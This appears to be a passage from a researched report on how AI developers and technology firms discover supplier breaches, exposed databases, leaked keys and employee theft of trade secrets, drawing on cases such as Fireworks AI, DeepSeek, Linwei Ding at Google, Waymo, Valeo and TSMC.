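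CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (2026) reports that Uber's alerts did not go off because the intruder logged in with valid credentials. Uber had created the storage for this provider, so it expected the provider's account to read files there. Oversight Institute's *Uber Breach Reveals Third-Party Cloud Security Risks* recommends watching instead for bulk downloads and for access at odd hours or from unfamiliar locations. A company can also restrict a supplier's key so that it works only from the supplier's own network. Any attempt to use a stolen key from elsewhere then fails and can trigger an alert.

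Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, is the closest of the three to a model developer. It had given Fireworks a key to storage containing records of users' coding sessions that Cursor was permitted to use for training. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the attacker got the key through Fireworks and copied data from the storage. A few records contained passwords or keys that Cursor had failed to remove. The attacker used these to get into other tools, and from there into archived source code and customer support emails.

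Cursor says its own monitoring identified the unauthorised activity, but doesn't say when or at which step. If the monitoring detected the attacker's first use of Fireworks' key, it did better than Uber's. If it detected the attacker only later, inside Cursor's other tools, the first theft had gone unnoticed. Either way, the attacker still placed a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace on 29 October, where it stayed for about 11 hours.

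Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, received its warning in stages, according to its *Fireworks AI incident* (2026). On 2 November, Fireworks AI told Notion that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which Notion concluded was only artificial test data. On 6 November, Fireworks said that customer data might be involved. Fireworks confirmed the final dataset on 8 November, and Notion found real chat transcripts in it.

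Notion doesn't say which intrusion exposed the transcripts. If it was the one on 24 October, the first warning came nine days later and the complete list came after 15 days. If it was the earlier one, the delays were at least 27 and 33 days. Notion's own alerts would have been of little use if the intruder copied the transcripts from Fireworks' machines.

Notion had also deleted all its data from Fireworks' systems on 4 November, before it knew that customers were affected. Deletion prevents further copying, but it can destroy the best record of what was there. Before deleting its data, a developer should save a list of the files and their hashes so that it can check the supplier's account later.

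OpenAI had a similar experience a year earlier with Mixpanel, which analysed how people used OpenAI's website. Mixpanel detected a breach on 8 November 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025). It gave OpenAI the affected dataset on 25 November, 17 days later. OpenAI told its users that the data was limited to details such as names, email addresses and approximate locations. A supplier that holds model weights could take just as long to work out what it has lost.

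### Why first reports understate the damage

Investigators usually begin with the system where they noticed the intruder and then follow the stolen keys to other systems, so their early reports cover only part of the damage. "No evidence of access" may mean that they checked the logs and found nothing, that they haven't checked yet, or that the logs don't exist.

Cursor's account of the incident expanded over time, much as Fireworks' did. Cursor's *Security notice* of 29 October described one tampered version of the extension and did not mention source code. The update 15 days later also reported a second tampered version, the archived code and the support emails.

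A developer that gets such a call can save time by assuming that the intruder has every key and file the supplier held, cancelling the keys that day, and investigating afterwards. This can disrupt the developer's own product, as it did when Cursor shut down more services than the evidence required and some of its features temporarily stopped working properly. But a few days of disruption is worth accepting if one of those keys opens the storage where the weights are.

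### How researchers find open databases

Researchers can find an exposed database without inside knowledge. In January 2025, just after the Chinese developer DeepSeek became famous for its R1 model, the security company Wiz examined DeepSeek's internet-facing systems. Wiz listed about 30 web addresses under DeepSeek's domain, then checked which ports, or numbered channels, accepted connections on the machines at those addresses. Websites normally use ports 80 and 443, but two of the machines also accepted connections on 8123 and 9000.

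Those ports led to a database that required no password. Wiz used an ordinary web browser to run a command that listed the database's tables. One table contained more than a million log entries dating back to 6 January, including users' chats and secret keys. Anyone who found the database could have taken full control of it. Wiz said it only looked at what was there, to stay within ethical limits.

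Wiz couldn't find a proper contact at DeepSeek. Wired reported that the researchers wrote to every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn profile they could find or guess. Nobody replied, but DeepSeek closed the database within half an hour.

When Wiz published its findings on 29 January, the oldest entries were 23 days old. Their age doesn't show when the exposure began, because DeepSeek could have collected logs privately for weeks before somebody opened the database to the internet. It is also unknown whether anyone else copied the data. Wiz's technology chief told Reuters that others had probably found the database too, because it was so easy to find.

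There is some evidence that outsiders find exposed databases quickly. Researchers showed in 2013 that one computer with a fast connection could check a given port on every ordinary internet address in under an hour, and criminals can use the same software. In 2020 the consumer research company Comparitech deliberately left a fake database open, and the first unauthorised request arrived within nine hours. That was a different type of database, so the time is only a rough guide. Still, a developer that learns of an exposure after several weeks should assume that someone has copied the contents unless its logs show otherwise.

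### Counting leaked keys

Programmers sometimes write a key into their code and then publish the code on GitHub. Others can still find the key after it is deleted, because Git keeps every earlier version. Researchers scan for text in the format of a known type of key, such as a fixed prefix followed by 40 random characters. Many matches are false positives, such as expired keys or made-up examples, so careful researchers send a harmless request to the service to see whether it accepts the key.

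In November 2025, Wiz reported on a survey of the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies. It found that 65% had leaked keys that it confirmed were valid. The percentage can't refer to all 50 companies, since 65% of 50 is 32.5. Wiz probably left out companies with no presence on GitHub.

Wiz searched more thoroughly than a standard scanner does, covering old versions, deleted copies of projects, and the personal accounts of employees and contributors. It also looked for keys to newer AI services, which many scanners don't recognise. A narrower search would have produced a lower figure, so the 65% isn't directly comparable with figures from other surveys.

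One of the keys gave access to about 1,000 private models on Hugging Face. Anyone who found it could have downloaded the models' weights without breaking into anything, and the download would have looked like an authorised user's. Many other leaked keys are less dangerous because they only let a stranger run up the owner's bill.

GitGuardian, a company that sells scanning software, counts leaked keys across all public code on GitHub. It found nearly 29 million new ones in 2025, of which more than 1.2 million were for AI services, up 81% from 2024. These figures measure something different from Wiz's survey, because most of the AI keys probably belong to customers of AI companies. If a student publishes an OpenAI key, for example, it gives access to the student's account, not to OpenAI's systems. Part of the increase comes from more people writing software that uses AI.

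### What journalists hear

In spring 2026, Anthropic had three exposures within about a month, and outsiders drew attention to all of them. The first was the unsecured store of unpublished documents that Nolan described in Fortune. It held close to 3,000 files, according to a researcher who reviewed them for the magazine. Anthropic's publishing system made uploaded files public unless someone changed the setting. The company closed off the store after the reporter's request for comment, which also served as the warning.

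The second was the leak of Claude Code's source code a few days later. The release included a source map, a file that programmers use to trace compressed code back to the original. Anyone could use it to reconstruct about half a million lines. Fortune's call had given Anthropic a chance to close the document store before the article appeared, but a researcher announced the source code leak on X, so the company learned of it when the public did.

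The third exposure concerned Claude Mythos Preview. On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a small group on a private online forum had been using the model since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and had legitimate access to some of Anthropic's systems. The group guessed the model's web address from the pattern of earlier addresses, partly using information from the Mercor breach. A member showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

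Anthropic said it was investigating the report and had no evidence that the access extended beyond a supplier's systems. By then the group had used the model for two weeks. The group's queries must have reached a machine running the model, so some record of them probably existed, but the queries would have looked like an authorised user's.

A demonstration is strong evidence of access, but journalists protect their sources, so the developer may have to work out for itself who was involved. Journalists also depend on people who want to talk. The members of this group told Bloomberg that they wanted to try new models, not cause harm.

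### From exposure to proof of copying

An outsider who finds an open database or a working key can prove that a theft was possible. To find out whether one happened, the developer has to check who read the files. Storage logs can show the time, internet address and amount of data for each download. The developer can then exclude downloads by its own staff and by the researcher who reported the problem, and any that remain may have been made by strangers.

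These logs are often missing. Amazon's cloud service, for example, doesn't record each time someone reads a stored file unless the customer turns that feature on. An intruder with full control of a database may also be able to delete its logs, and anyone who found DeepSeek's database had that control.

After cancelling a leaked key, the developer still needs the records of its earlier use to check whether a thief has already downloaded the weights.

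### Warnings that nobody reads

A programmer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a key on GitHub that gave access to at least 60 of the company's models, including unreleased ones and some trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla. GitGuardian's automatic system emailed the programmer about the key on 2 March 2025, according to the security journalist Brian Krebs. The key still worked on 30 April, 59 days later, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. The team told GitGuardian to submit the report through xAI's reward programme for security flaws, but the code disappeared from GitHub a few hours later.

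The automatic email went to the person who had made the mistake, and they may have missed it, taken it for spam or been too embarrassed to report it. Wiz had similar trouble after its survey, when nearly half of its warnings to AI companies didn't reach anyone or got no reply.

GitGuardian has also retested keys that it had confirmed as working in 2022, and well over half still worked years later. Some of the owners had presumably received a warning.

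Developers can make themselves easier to reach at almost no cost. Under a widely used standard called security.txt, a company posts a text file at a fixed address on its website telling researchers whom to contact. Suppliers also need a named contact, preferably someone who can cancel keys at night and at weekends. The company should occasionally send itself a test warning, because a listed address may belong to someone who has left.

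## Employees who took secrets from AI companies

An employee's theft can look like ordinary work in the logs, so the first sign of it may be something the employee does elsewhere, such as starting a business or joining a competitor. The best-documented case at an AI company is that of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who secretly ran a start-up in China while copying Google's files.

### How Ding copied the files

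Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI supercomputers, in which thousands of chips work together to train a single model. His job gave him access to confidential documents about Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and the systems that connect them.

According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding uploaded files to a personal Google account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He pasted material from internal documents into Apple's Notes app on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs, and uploaded the PDFs. According to The Wire China's account of the trial, he converted 129 files on the first day and had uploaded nearly 600 by the end of July.

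Google had data loss prevention software, but pasting removed the details it relied on. Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, testified that these details included the authors' Google identifiers and the internal folder a document came from. Many of the PDFs' names matched Google's codenames for its chips, so a search for those codenames might have caught some of the uploads, though it would also have flagged legitimate notes by many employees.

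### The upload that Google noticed

On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded 66 more files to a second personal account, and this time Google's security staff noticed. Some of the files contained information about Google employees, so the staff suspected he might be planning to leave and take colleagues with him.

Bradley Fuller, a Google investigator, questioned Ding by video on 8 December. Ding said that he had no other job and wasn't looking for one, and that he had kept the files as evidence of his work. He signed a statement that he had searched all his devices and accounts and permanently deleted any confidential Google information. Fuller then closed the case. Google knew only about the 66 files, which were about 5% of what Ding had uploaded.

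Google could not check the signed statement because it had no access to Ding's own devices. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the earlier files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December. He must have downloaded them after he signed, so the statement was certainly false within days.

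Fuller could have checked some of Ding's answers against published information. On 24 November, Ding had presented his company, Zhisuan, at an event in Beijing held by MiraclePlus, a Chinese investment firm that trains and funds start-ups. The next day MiraclePlus published a description of Zhisuan and a biography of Ding that mentioned his work at Google. Both had been public for 13 days, though probably in Chinese, when Ding denied having another job.

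Google's own records also placed Ding's badge and laptop in different locations, because he had given the badge to an intern, who scanned it at his office on 4, 6 and 8 December. Google's "Impossible Location Signal" was supposed to alert security staff when an employee's badge and network connection were in different places, but according to The Wire China, Google failed to flag the mismatch. Checking the badge records against the laptop's location would have shown Fuller that Ding was deceiving his employer, though perhaps not why.

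### The tip about Beijing

Two days after resigning, Ding tried to open internal documents, including some he had no permission to read. Late that night, someone outside Google, whose identity is not publicly known, told the company about his presentation in Beijing. Google suspended his network access within an hour, searched the records of his past activity, and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023.

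The indictment dates Google's discovery to "on or about" 29 December, and the table uses that date. If the tip came late on 28 December, as the trial account suggests, the delay was a day shorter.

| Date | Event | Days since first upload |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | First upload | 0 |
| 2 May 2023 | Last upload to the first account | 346 |
| 24 November 2023 | Presentation in Beijing | 552 |
| 2 December 2023 | Upload of 66 files | 560 |
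| 8 December 2023 | Google questions Ding and closes the case | 566 |
| 29 December 2023 | Google learns of the presentation and finds the earlier uploads | 587 |
| 5 March 2024 | Grand jury indicts Ding | 654 |

Ding had already held some of the files for 18 months by the day of the presentation, and the tip reached Google 35 days later. A faster tip could not have prevented the copying, but it could have prevented the download to his own computer in December if Google had arranged to freeze his personal account in time.

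Google cut off Ding's network access that night but did not lock his laptop until about 8:30 the next morning. In the half hour before that, Ding deleted thousands of PDFs from the laptop and emptied the trash. The deletions did little damage because Google's logs recorded them and the FBI later found more than 1,000 of the files in his personal account. A thief who had moved the files to a portable drive instead could have destroyed the best evidence of what he took. Companies should therefore lock an employee's laptop and account at the same time.

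The tip came just in time for the FBI to act before Ding's one-way flight to Beijing on 7 January. Google collected the laptop on 4 January and referred the case to the FBI the next day, and the FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January. In the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*, the head of the FBI's San Francisco office said that existing relationships with companies allow it to speed up such investigations.

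### Why the tip mattered

Google and the audience at the Beijing event each knew only part of what Ding was doing, and neither part was alarming by itself. Google knew that Ding was an employee and had copied some files, but not that he had a company. The audience knew about the company, but many of them probably thought he had left Google, because MiraclePlus described his work there as something he had done "previously".

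Suppose, as a rough calculation with invented numbers, that one in 50 employees caught uploading a few dozen files is stealing for a new business, and that these thieves are 100 times as likely as the other 49 to be secretly running a competing company. Discovering that an employee secretly runs one would then raise the odds of theft from 1:49 to about 2:1, or from a 2% chance to about 67%. That is more than enough to justify searching a year and a half of logs, though it isn't proof.

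Because of the tip, Google also knew whose logs to search. Its software for tracking uploads and downloads records about six million events a day, according to The Wire China. At that rate, it would have recorded about 2.1 billion events during the 346 days of Ding's main uploads. Prosecutors eventually counted 1,255 documents, or about one for every 1.7 million events. If Ding produced an average share of the events for a company of roughly 180,000 people, about one in nine of his events was an upload of one of these documents, so an investigator looking only at his records could hardly miss them.

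Google found the earlier uploads only because it still had the records. If it had kept them for 90 days, a common limit, they would have gone back only to the end of September 2023. Google would have seen the 66 files it already knew about but none of the earlier uploads, which had stopped 241 days before the tip.

### Who could have warned Google sooner

Many outsiders knew about Ding's work outside Google long before December 2023. Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi, a Chinese technology start-up, offered him the post of chief technology officer in June 2022, and by December 2022 he was meeting investors on its behalf. In April 2023 he and Rongshu's chairman pitched a new venture to three well-known investment firms. The investors had no obvious reason to tell Google, and pitches from people with Google experience were not unusual.

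When Ding applied to MiraclePlus's programme, he named as a reference a Google vice president who had never met him. Prosecutors said that Ding had created the email address he gave for the man. A MiraclePlus intern wrote to that address and received a friendly reply. If the intern had instead contacted the vice president through Google, the company would probably have learned of the application about four months before the tip.

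The Google intern who scanned Ding's badge also knew something was odd, but testified that colleagues often swiped badges for each other after Google began requiring office attendance. She said he hadn't told her he was raising money in China. The favour probably looked to her like a way around an unpopular attendance rule, which would explain why she didn't report it. Google learned about the scans from camera footage after the tip.

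These people noticed Ding only because he was looking for money and customers. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he sent the files to anyone, or even opened them after uploading them to his account. If he had kept them to use quietly in a job at another company, there would have been no presentation and probably no tip. The theft went undiscovered for 19 months, although the judge later called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

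### The court case and the sanctions

On 29 January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief intend to benefit a foreign government or know that the theft will do so. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions for lack of evidence of such intent or knowledge but let the theft convictions stand, Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

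The timing of the thefts was central to that ruling. Prosecutors had evidence that in September and October 2023 Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies. At a hearing described in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, Chhabria doubted that this evidence showed what Ding intended when he uploaded the files months earlier. Prosecutors replied that Ding could have had the plan since May 2022. A developer investigating an employee faces a similar problem, because logs can date the copying precisely without showing what the employee meant to do with the files.

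On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Ding has appealed his conviction.

In October, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three investment entities connected to MiraclePlus. VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The sanctions give other investors a reason to check whether a founder has left his old employer. They may also make investors more cautious about advertising a founder's background, and publicity is what exposed Ding.

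### Whether an indictment tells the victim anything

A US grand jury, a panel of citizens that hears prosecutors' evidence and decides whether to charge someone, indicted Ding 67 days after Google found the uploads. Prosecutors made the indictment public the next day. Google already knew the basic facts because it had reported the theft.

This order of events is probably typical for trade secrets, because prosecutors need the owner's help to prove that it took reasonable measures to protect its secrets. Both of Ding's indictments describe Google's guards, badges, network controls and staff training at length. A company could learn of its own loss from an indictment if its documents were among files stolen from someone else. For example, a customer's employee might have taken confidential specifications that a chip supplier had given the customer.

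The investigation can still help the victim establish what was taken. Google could see Ding's uploads in its logs, but the FBI had a warrant to search his personal accounts and could count the files there. The published total grew as the case went on. The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) mentioned more than 500 confidential files, the second indictment mentioned more than 1,000, and prosecutors at the trial cited 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors include only what they expect to prove, so Google may have known the larger figures earlier.

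Other AI developers had more to learn from the indictment than Google did. It described the badge trick and explained the Notes method step by step, so their security teams could search their logs for employees who had turned large numbers of notes into PDFs and uploaded them.

The indictment gave less detail about how Google discovered the theft. Prosecutors wrote only that Google "learned" of the presentation, which could mean that its own staff had found the MiraclePlus page. The outside tip became widely known only through the trial, almost two years later. Counts based on indictments therefore probably overstate how often companies catch thieves themselves.

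An indictment contains accusations that may not be proved, and half of the 14 counts in Ding's second indictment failed. Anyone who relied on the February 2025 announcement would have believed that Ding stole the files to benefit the Chinese government, but Judge Chhabria found that prosecutors had not proved this.

### xAI and its former engineers

In a later case, xAI found the first sign of a suspected theft in its logs. On 28 August 2025 the company sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, for taking confidential information about its Grok models. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses him of stealing trade secrets, breaking his employment agreement, unlawfully accessing computer data, and committing fraud.

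According to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*, Li allegedly copied the files to his own devices on 25 July 2025, the day he received the second payment from a sale of company shares worth millions of dollars. He resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI that was due to start on 19 August. xAI says it discovered the copying on 11 August, 17 days after it happened, during a routine review of its security software's logs.

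PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology* reports that Li allegedly deleted his browser history and system logs, and renamed and compressed files. The security software presumably kept its own record, which he either couldn't reach or didn't know about. According to the complaint, he gave xAI a handwritten admission that he had taken its secrets during meetings on 14 and 15 August, with his criminal defence lawyer present.

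The discovery times of 17 and 587 days are not a fair measure of the two companies' security. Li resigned almost immediately after the alleged copying, so a review of his last few weeks would have had a good chance of finding it. Ding stayed at Google for nearly eight months after his main uploads ended, so a review of only the last 90 days before his resignation would have missed them all. To catch someone like Ding, a company has to check a departing employee's whole record, at least if the employee had access to its most valuable secrets.

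xAI's date for the discovery also comes from xAI, which had an interest in showing that it protects its secrets. Google's account had a harder test, because its investigators testified under oath and the defence could question them.

Discovering what an employee took is easier than showing that a competitor wanted it. In September 2025, xAI also sued OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025) reports that xAI accused OpenAI of hiring at least eight of its employees to get its secrets, and of enticing Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, to steal source code. It is less clear how xAI came to suspect Fraiture.

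Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI in February 2026 because xAI had shown little except that eight people left for OpenAI at about the same time. She dismissed a new version of the suit on 15 June. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, Lin considered it routine for employers to ask candidates about their past projects.

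A wave of departures to one competitor is weak evidence of theft, because AI engineers change jobs often and the competitor may be paying more. It is still a good reason for a company to review the logs of everyone who left, which takes little effort and can be done without accusing anyone.

### When the new employer knows first

A new employer may also find out about stolen files before the old one does. In September 2025 Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, sued its competitor Mercor and a former Scale employee whom Mercor had hired. Scale alleged that he had taken more than 100 confidential documents. Mercor said the employee had told it about old files in a personal Google Drive, and that it had never opened them. It is unclear what first alerted Scale.

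An honest employer that finds a new employee has brought files from another company has good reason to tell that company, since using the files could lead to a lawsuit. But it can also have the employee delete the files without telling the old employer, which may then never learn of the loss. A dishonest employer that wanted the files has even less reason to report them.

Ding and Li both left their employers, which gave security staff a reason to look into them. An employee who stays and passes files to a foreign government or a competitor for years gives them no such reason, and has no start-up for an outsider to notice.

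## How thefts in self-driving cars and chips came to light

Companies that build self-driving cars and computer chips have been suing over stolen secrets for years, and their court records describe how they discovered the thefts in more detail than most AI cases do. Some of these discoveries became famous as lucky accidents, such as an email sent to the wrong person. In two of the best-known accidents, the company already knew or suspected that employees had copied its files, and then learned by chance that a competitor seemed to be using them.

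### Waymo and the supplier's email

Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project. Its cars use lidar, a sensor that measures distances by bouncing laser pulses off objects. Anthony Levandowski, who ran the lidar team, started taking files in late 2015 while planning to leave. The earliest theft in the Department of Justice's indictment dates from 19 November.

On 11 December 2015, Levandowski downloaded more than 14,000 files (9.7 gigabytes) from a password-protected server, as Judge Alsup found in *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc. et al* (2017), an early ruling in the lawsuit that followed. Three days later, he connected a portable storage device to his work laptop for about eight hours, and on 18 December he wiped the laptop. He resigned without notice on 27 January 2016. That August, Uber bought his new business, Otto, for about $680 million and put him in charge of its self-driving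 cars.

Waymo became suspicious in the summer of 2016, when several employees abruptly left to join Anthony Levandowski, a former Waymo engineer. It looked into their departures, and around October a Google security engineer found that Levandowski had downloaded company files. On 13 December, Gorilla Circuits, which supplied lidar components to Waymo, accidentally copied a Waymo employee into an email exchange headed "OTTO FILES". The attached drawings showed a circuit board for Uber that, according to Waymo, closely resembled its own.

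News stories often treat the email, which arrived 368 days after the big download, as the discovery of the theft, but Waymo had already found the downloads in October. Uber's lawyers argued that Waymo should have sued then. Judge Alsup replied that Waymo had reasonably waited for evidence that someone was using the files.

Google could have found the downloads much sooner. They were 47 days old when Levandowski resigned, so a routine check of his last two months would have covered them. By then or soon after, Stroz Friedberg, a firm of computer investigators, was also examining his devices. Uber's side had hired the firm to check what he had brought with him before Uber bought his company. Nobody involved had much reason to tell Google. According to the firm's *Stroz Report*, it signed an agreement on the work in March 2016, about half a year before Google's engineer found the downloads.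 It also promised Levandowski's lawyer not to pass Google's information to the lawyers for Uber and Otto, except as that agreement allowed.

The drawings also led Waymo to a wrong conclusion. Its expert studied them, along with a document that Otto had filed with the state of Nevada, and predicted under oath that Uber's lidar sent and received its beams through a single shared lens, which would have infringed Waymo's patents. Waymo's side later saw the actual device, which didn't use that design, and Alsup called the expert "flat-out wrong". But he also found that the device included some specific choices copied from Waymo's circuit boards, and that Uber had no convincing explanation for them.

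### Valeo and the shared screen

Valeo, a French car-parts company, makes ultrasonic sensors that help cars park. Around 2020, Mercedes-Benz chose Valeo's German unit to supply the sensors for a new parking system and Nvidia to write the software, so Valeo and Nvidia engineers met regularly by video.

Valeo's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2023) describes how one of its engineers, Mohammad Moniruzzaman, took the company's parking software on 13 April 2021. Valeo's system blocked transfers from its shared drive to outside accounts, but let employees share files from their individual storage after a warning. So Moniruzzaman copied the code into his own storage, then shared it with his private email account. The archive he downloaded contained more than 27,000 files. Seventeen minutes after the download, he removed the private account's access.

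Moniruzzaman left for Nvidia at the end of August and worked on the same Mercedes project there. On 8 March 2022, he shared his screen to show slides in a meeting with Valeo. When he minimised the slides, a window of source code appeared. Valeo's engineers recognised the code as their own, and one of them, Dieter Henz, took a screenshot before another participant told Moniruzzaman that he was still sharing his screen.

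By then he had held the code for 329 days. Valeo's system had warned him about sharing the files, but nobody at Valeo seems to have followed up on the warning. The discovery also depended on an unusual arrangement that required the thief to meet with the people who had written the stolen code. If he had taken it to almost any other project, no one in the meeting would have recognised it.

### Tesla and the old email address

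Tesla's lawsuit against Zoox, a start-up developing robotic taxis, was over documents about running warehouses, though it is often grouped with the self-driving cases. Tesla's *Complaint for Damages and Injunctive Relief* (2019) dates the first theft to 1 November 2018, when a warehouse manager, Scott Turner, emailed files to himself with the note "you sly dog you". He resigned about a month later to join Zoox.

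On 12 March 2019 another former employee, who had moved to Zoox, emailed a document with Zoox's logo to a colleague, Sydney Cooper, at Cooper's old Tesla address. The sender's email program had probably filled in the address automatically. The document was a lightly edited version of a Tesla procedure and still mentioned another internal Tesla document. Three days later, Turner made the same mistake.

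Tesla already knew about some of the copying. It had questioned Cooper on 27 February, the day after she resigned, about allegations that she was passing documents to Turner. She denied it until Tesla showed her two of the documents. The complaint doesn't identify the source of the allegations, which could have been a colleague, Tesla's own email records or someone at Zoox.

The emails were useful only because Tesla still received messages sent to Cooper's address and somebody read them. Many companies close a departing employee's mailbox, so the sender gets an error message and the company never sees the email.

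### Two engineers at Apple

Apple discovered two thefts from its secret car project because co-workers noticed something odd. In the first, Xiaolang Zhang, who designed circuit boards, returned from paternity leave on 30 April 2018 and told his supervisor that he was resigning to be near his sick mother in China. Later in the meeting he said he would be working for XMotors (now Xpeng), a Chinese electric-car company. The supervisor found him evasive and called in Apple's security staff, according to an FBI agent's affidavit (Proudfoot, *Criminal Complaint*, 2018).

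Security staff took his devices and cut off his access that day, and began reviewing his records the next day. In one database of technical documents, he had generated 3,390 log entries on 28 and 29 April, compared with 1,484 in the nine months from July 2017 to March 2018. His daily rate on those two days was about 300 times normal. Cameras had also recorded him leaving a building that Saturday night with a large box. On 2 May, when Apple's investigators told him what they knew, he admitted taking data and equipment.

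Software could easily have spotted a 300-fold increase, but the affidavit doesn't mention any alarm. The evidence was in Apple's logs for two days before the supervisor's suspicion gave anyone reason to check them. Zhang also admitted taking two circuit boards and a server before his leave began on 1 April, so Apple had missed part of the theft for at least a month.

In the second case, a colleague saw Jizhong Chen photographing a secure work area with a wide-angle lens on 11 January 2019, the South China Morning Post reported. Apple then opened an investigation, according to CNN (2019). Chen had joined the project about six months earlier. The FBI arrested him the day before he was due to fly to China, where he had applied for a job with a self-driving car company (*Chinese engineer charged in theft of Apple car secrets*, 2019). Chen said the pictures were for job applications within Apple.

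### Memory chips and TSMC's newest process

The chip cases involve more money, but less is public about how they began. Micron, an American maker of memory chips, lost secrets when several employees of its Taiwanese subsidiary moved to UMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer. UMC was developing memory technology for Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-backed company. US prosecutors said one of the employees, Kenny Wang, had downloaded more than 900 confidential files before leaving Micron in 2016.

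Someone had discovered the theft by February 2017, when Taiwanese investigators searched UMC's offices, but it is unclear what the first sign was. UMC pleaded guilty in the United States in October 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. It admitted that its IT department had found Micron material on a UMC computer, and that a senior manager had then approved laptops not connected to UMC's network so that the department would not detect any more. A judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua in 2024 after a trial.

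South Korean prosecutors have charged several former employees of Samsung and SK Hynix, the country's two big memory-chip makers. In February 2025, a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing manufacturing technology to CXMT, a Chinese memory-chip company. In December 2025, prosecutors charged ten more people over a newer Samsung process. They said one researcher copied hundreds of manufacturing steps into a notebook by hand. A former SK Hynix employee printed thousands of pages before leaving for Huawei in 2022, and police arrested her when she returned to South Korea in 2024.

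South Korea's intelligence service looks for technology leaks and passes cases to the police and prosecutors, so some of these investigations may have begun with a government tip. When prosecutors announce a case, they focus on the crime and the harm to the country and seldom say who first noticed the leak.

The chip manufacturer TSMC is the clearest example of detection by internal monitoring. In August 2025 it announced that routine monitoring had detected unauthorised activity, which involved its new 2-nanometre process. Taiwanese prosecutors charged three engineers that month. The prosecutors said that from the second half of 2023 to the first half of 2025, a former TSMC engineer who had moved to the equipment maker Tokyo Electron asked two former colleagues still at TSMC for confidential documents, which he photographed.

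A photograph of a screen leaves no file transfer for data loss prevention software to catch, which may explain why detection took so long.

### Comparing the first signs

In the table, the delay runs from the first known theft to the day the company learned that someone had taken its secrets. "Inside" includes both observations by the company's staff and software alarms.

| Case | First known taking | First sign | Delay | Source of first sign | Outcome |
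|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo and Uber | 19 November 2015 | Summer 2016: employees left to join Levandowski | About 11 months | Inside | Settlement; Levandowski pleaded guilty |
| Valeo and Nvidia | 13 April 2021 | 8 March 2022: code on a shared screen | 329 days | Outside | Engineer convicted; companies settled |
| Tesla and Zoox | 1 November 2018 | By 27 February 2019: allegations about Cooper | At most 118 days | Unclear | Settlement |
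| Apple, Zhang | Before 1 April 2018 (equipment); 28 April (data) | 30 April 2018: evasive resignation meeting | Over a month for equipment; up to 4 days for data | Inside | Guilty plea |
| Apple, Chen | Second half of 2018 or January 2019 | 11 January 2019: colleague saw him taking photographs | At most about 6 months | Inside | Criminal charge |
| Micron and UMC | By 2016 | Unclear; search in February 2017 | Unclear | Unclear | UMC pleaded guilty; Fujian Jinhua acquitted |
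| Samsung and CXMT | About 2016 | Unclear | Unclear, probably years | Unclear | Prison sentence; further charges |
| SK Hynix and Huawei | 2022 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Conviction |
| TSMC | Second half of 2023 | 2025: routine monitoring | About 2 years | Inside | Three engineers charged in August 2025 |

Four of the nine first signs came from inside the company, one came from outside and four are unclear. The outside share could therefore be anywhere from one in nine to five in nine, which is too wide a range to compare usefully with Mandiant's figures for hacking. Still, people inside the company clearly mattered more than the famous accidents suggest. In three of the four inside cases, somebody noticed a person's behaviour before anyone examined the logs. TSMC's is the only one in which monitoring is known to have raised the alarm by itself.

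Waymo, Valeo and Tesla all got outside evidence that a competitor was using their stolen material because the competitor's staff or supplier made a mistake. A company's logs cover only its own network, so it can discover copying by itself but usually needs outside evidence to discover that the material is being used.

The victim companies themselves made both the fastest and the slowest known discoveries. Apple caught most of Zhang's copying within days because he resigned immediately afterwards and his supervisor was suspicious. TSMC took about two years, apparently because two of the engineers involved still worked there and had legitimate access.

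### Why court cases are a biased sample

A company can't sue over a theft it never discovers, and it seldom sues unless it can identify a thief it could take to court. Defendants are therefore almost never foreign intelligence services, or careful employees who memorise a design and never send an email about it.

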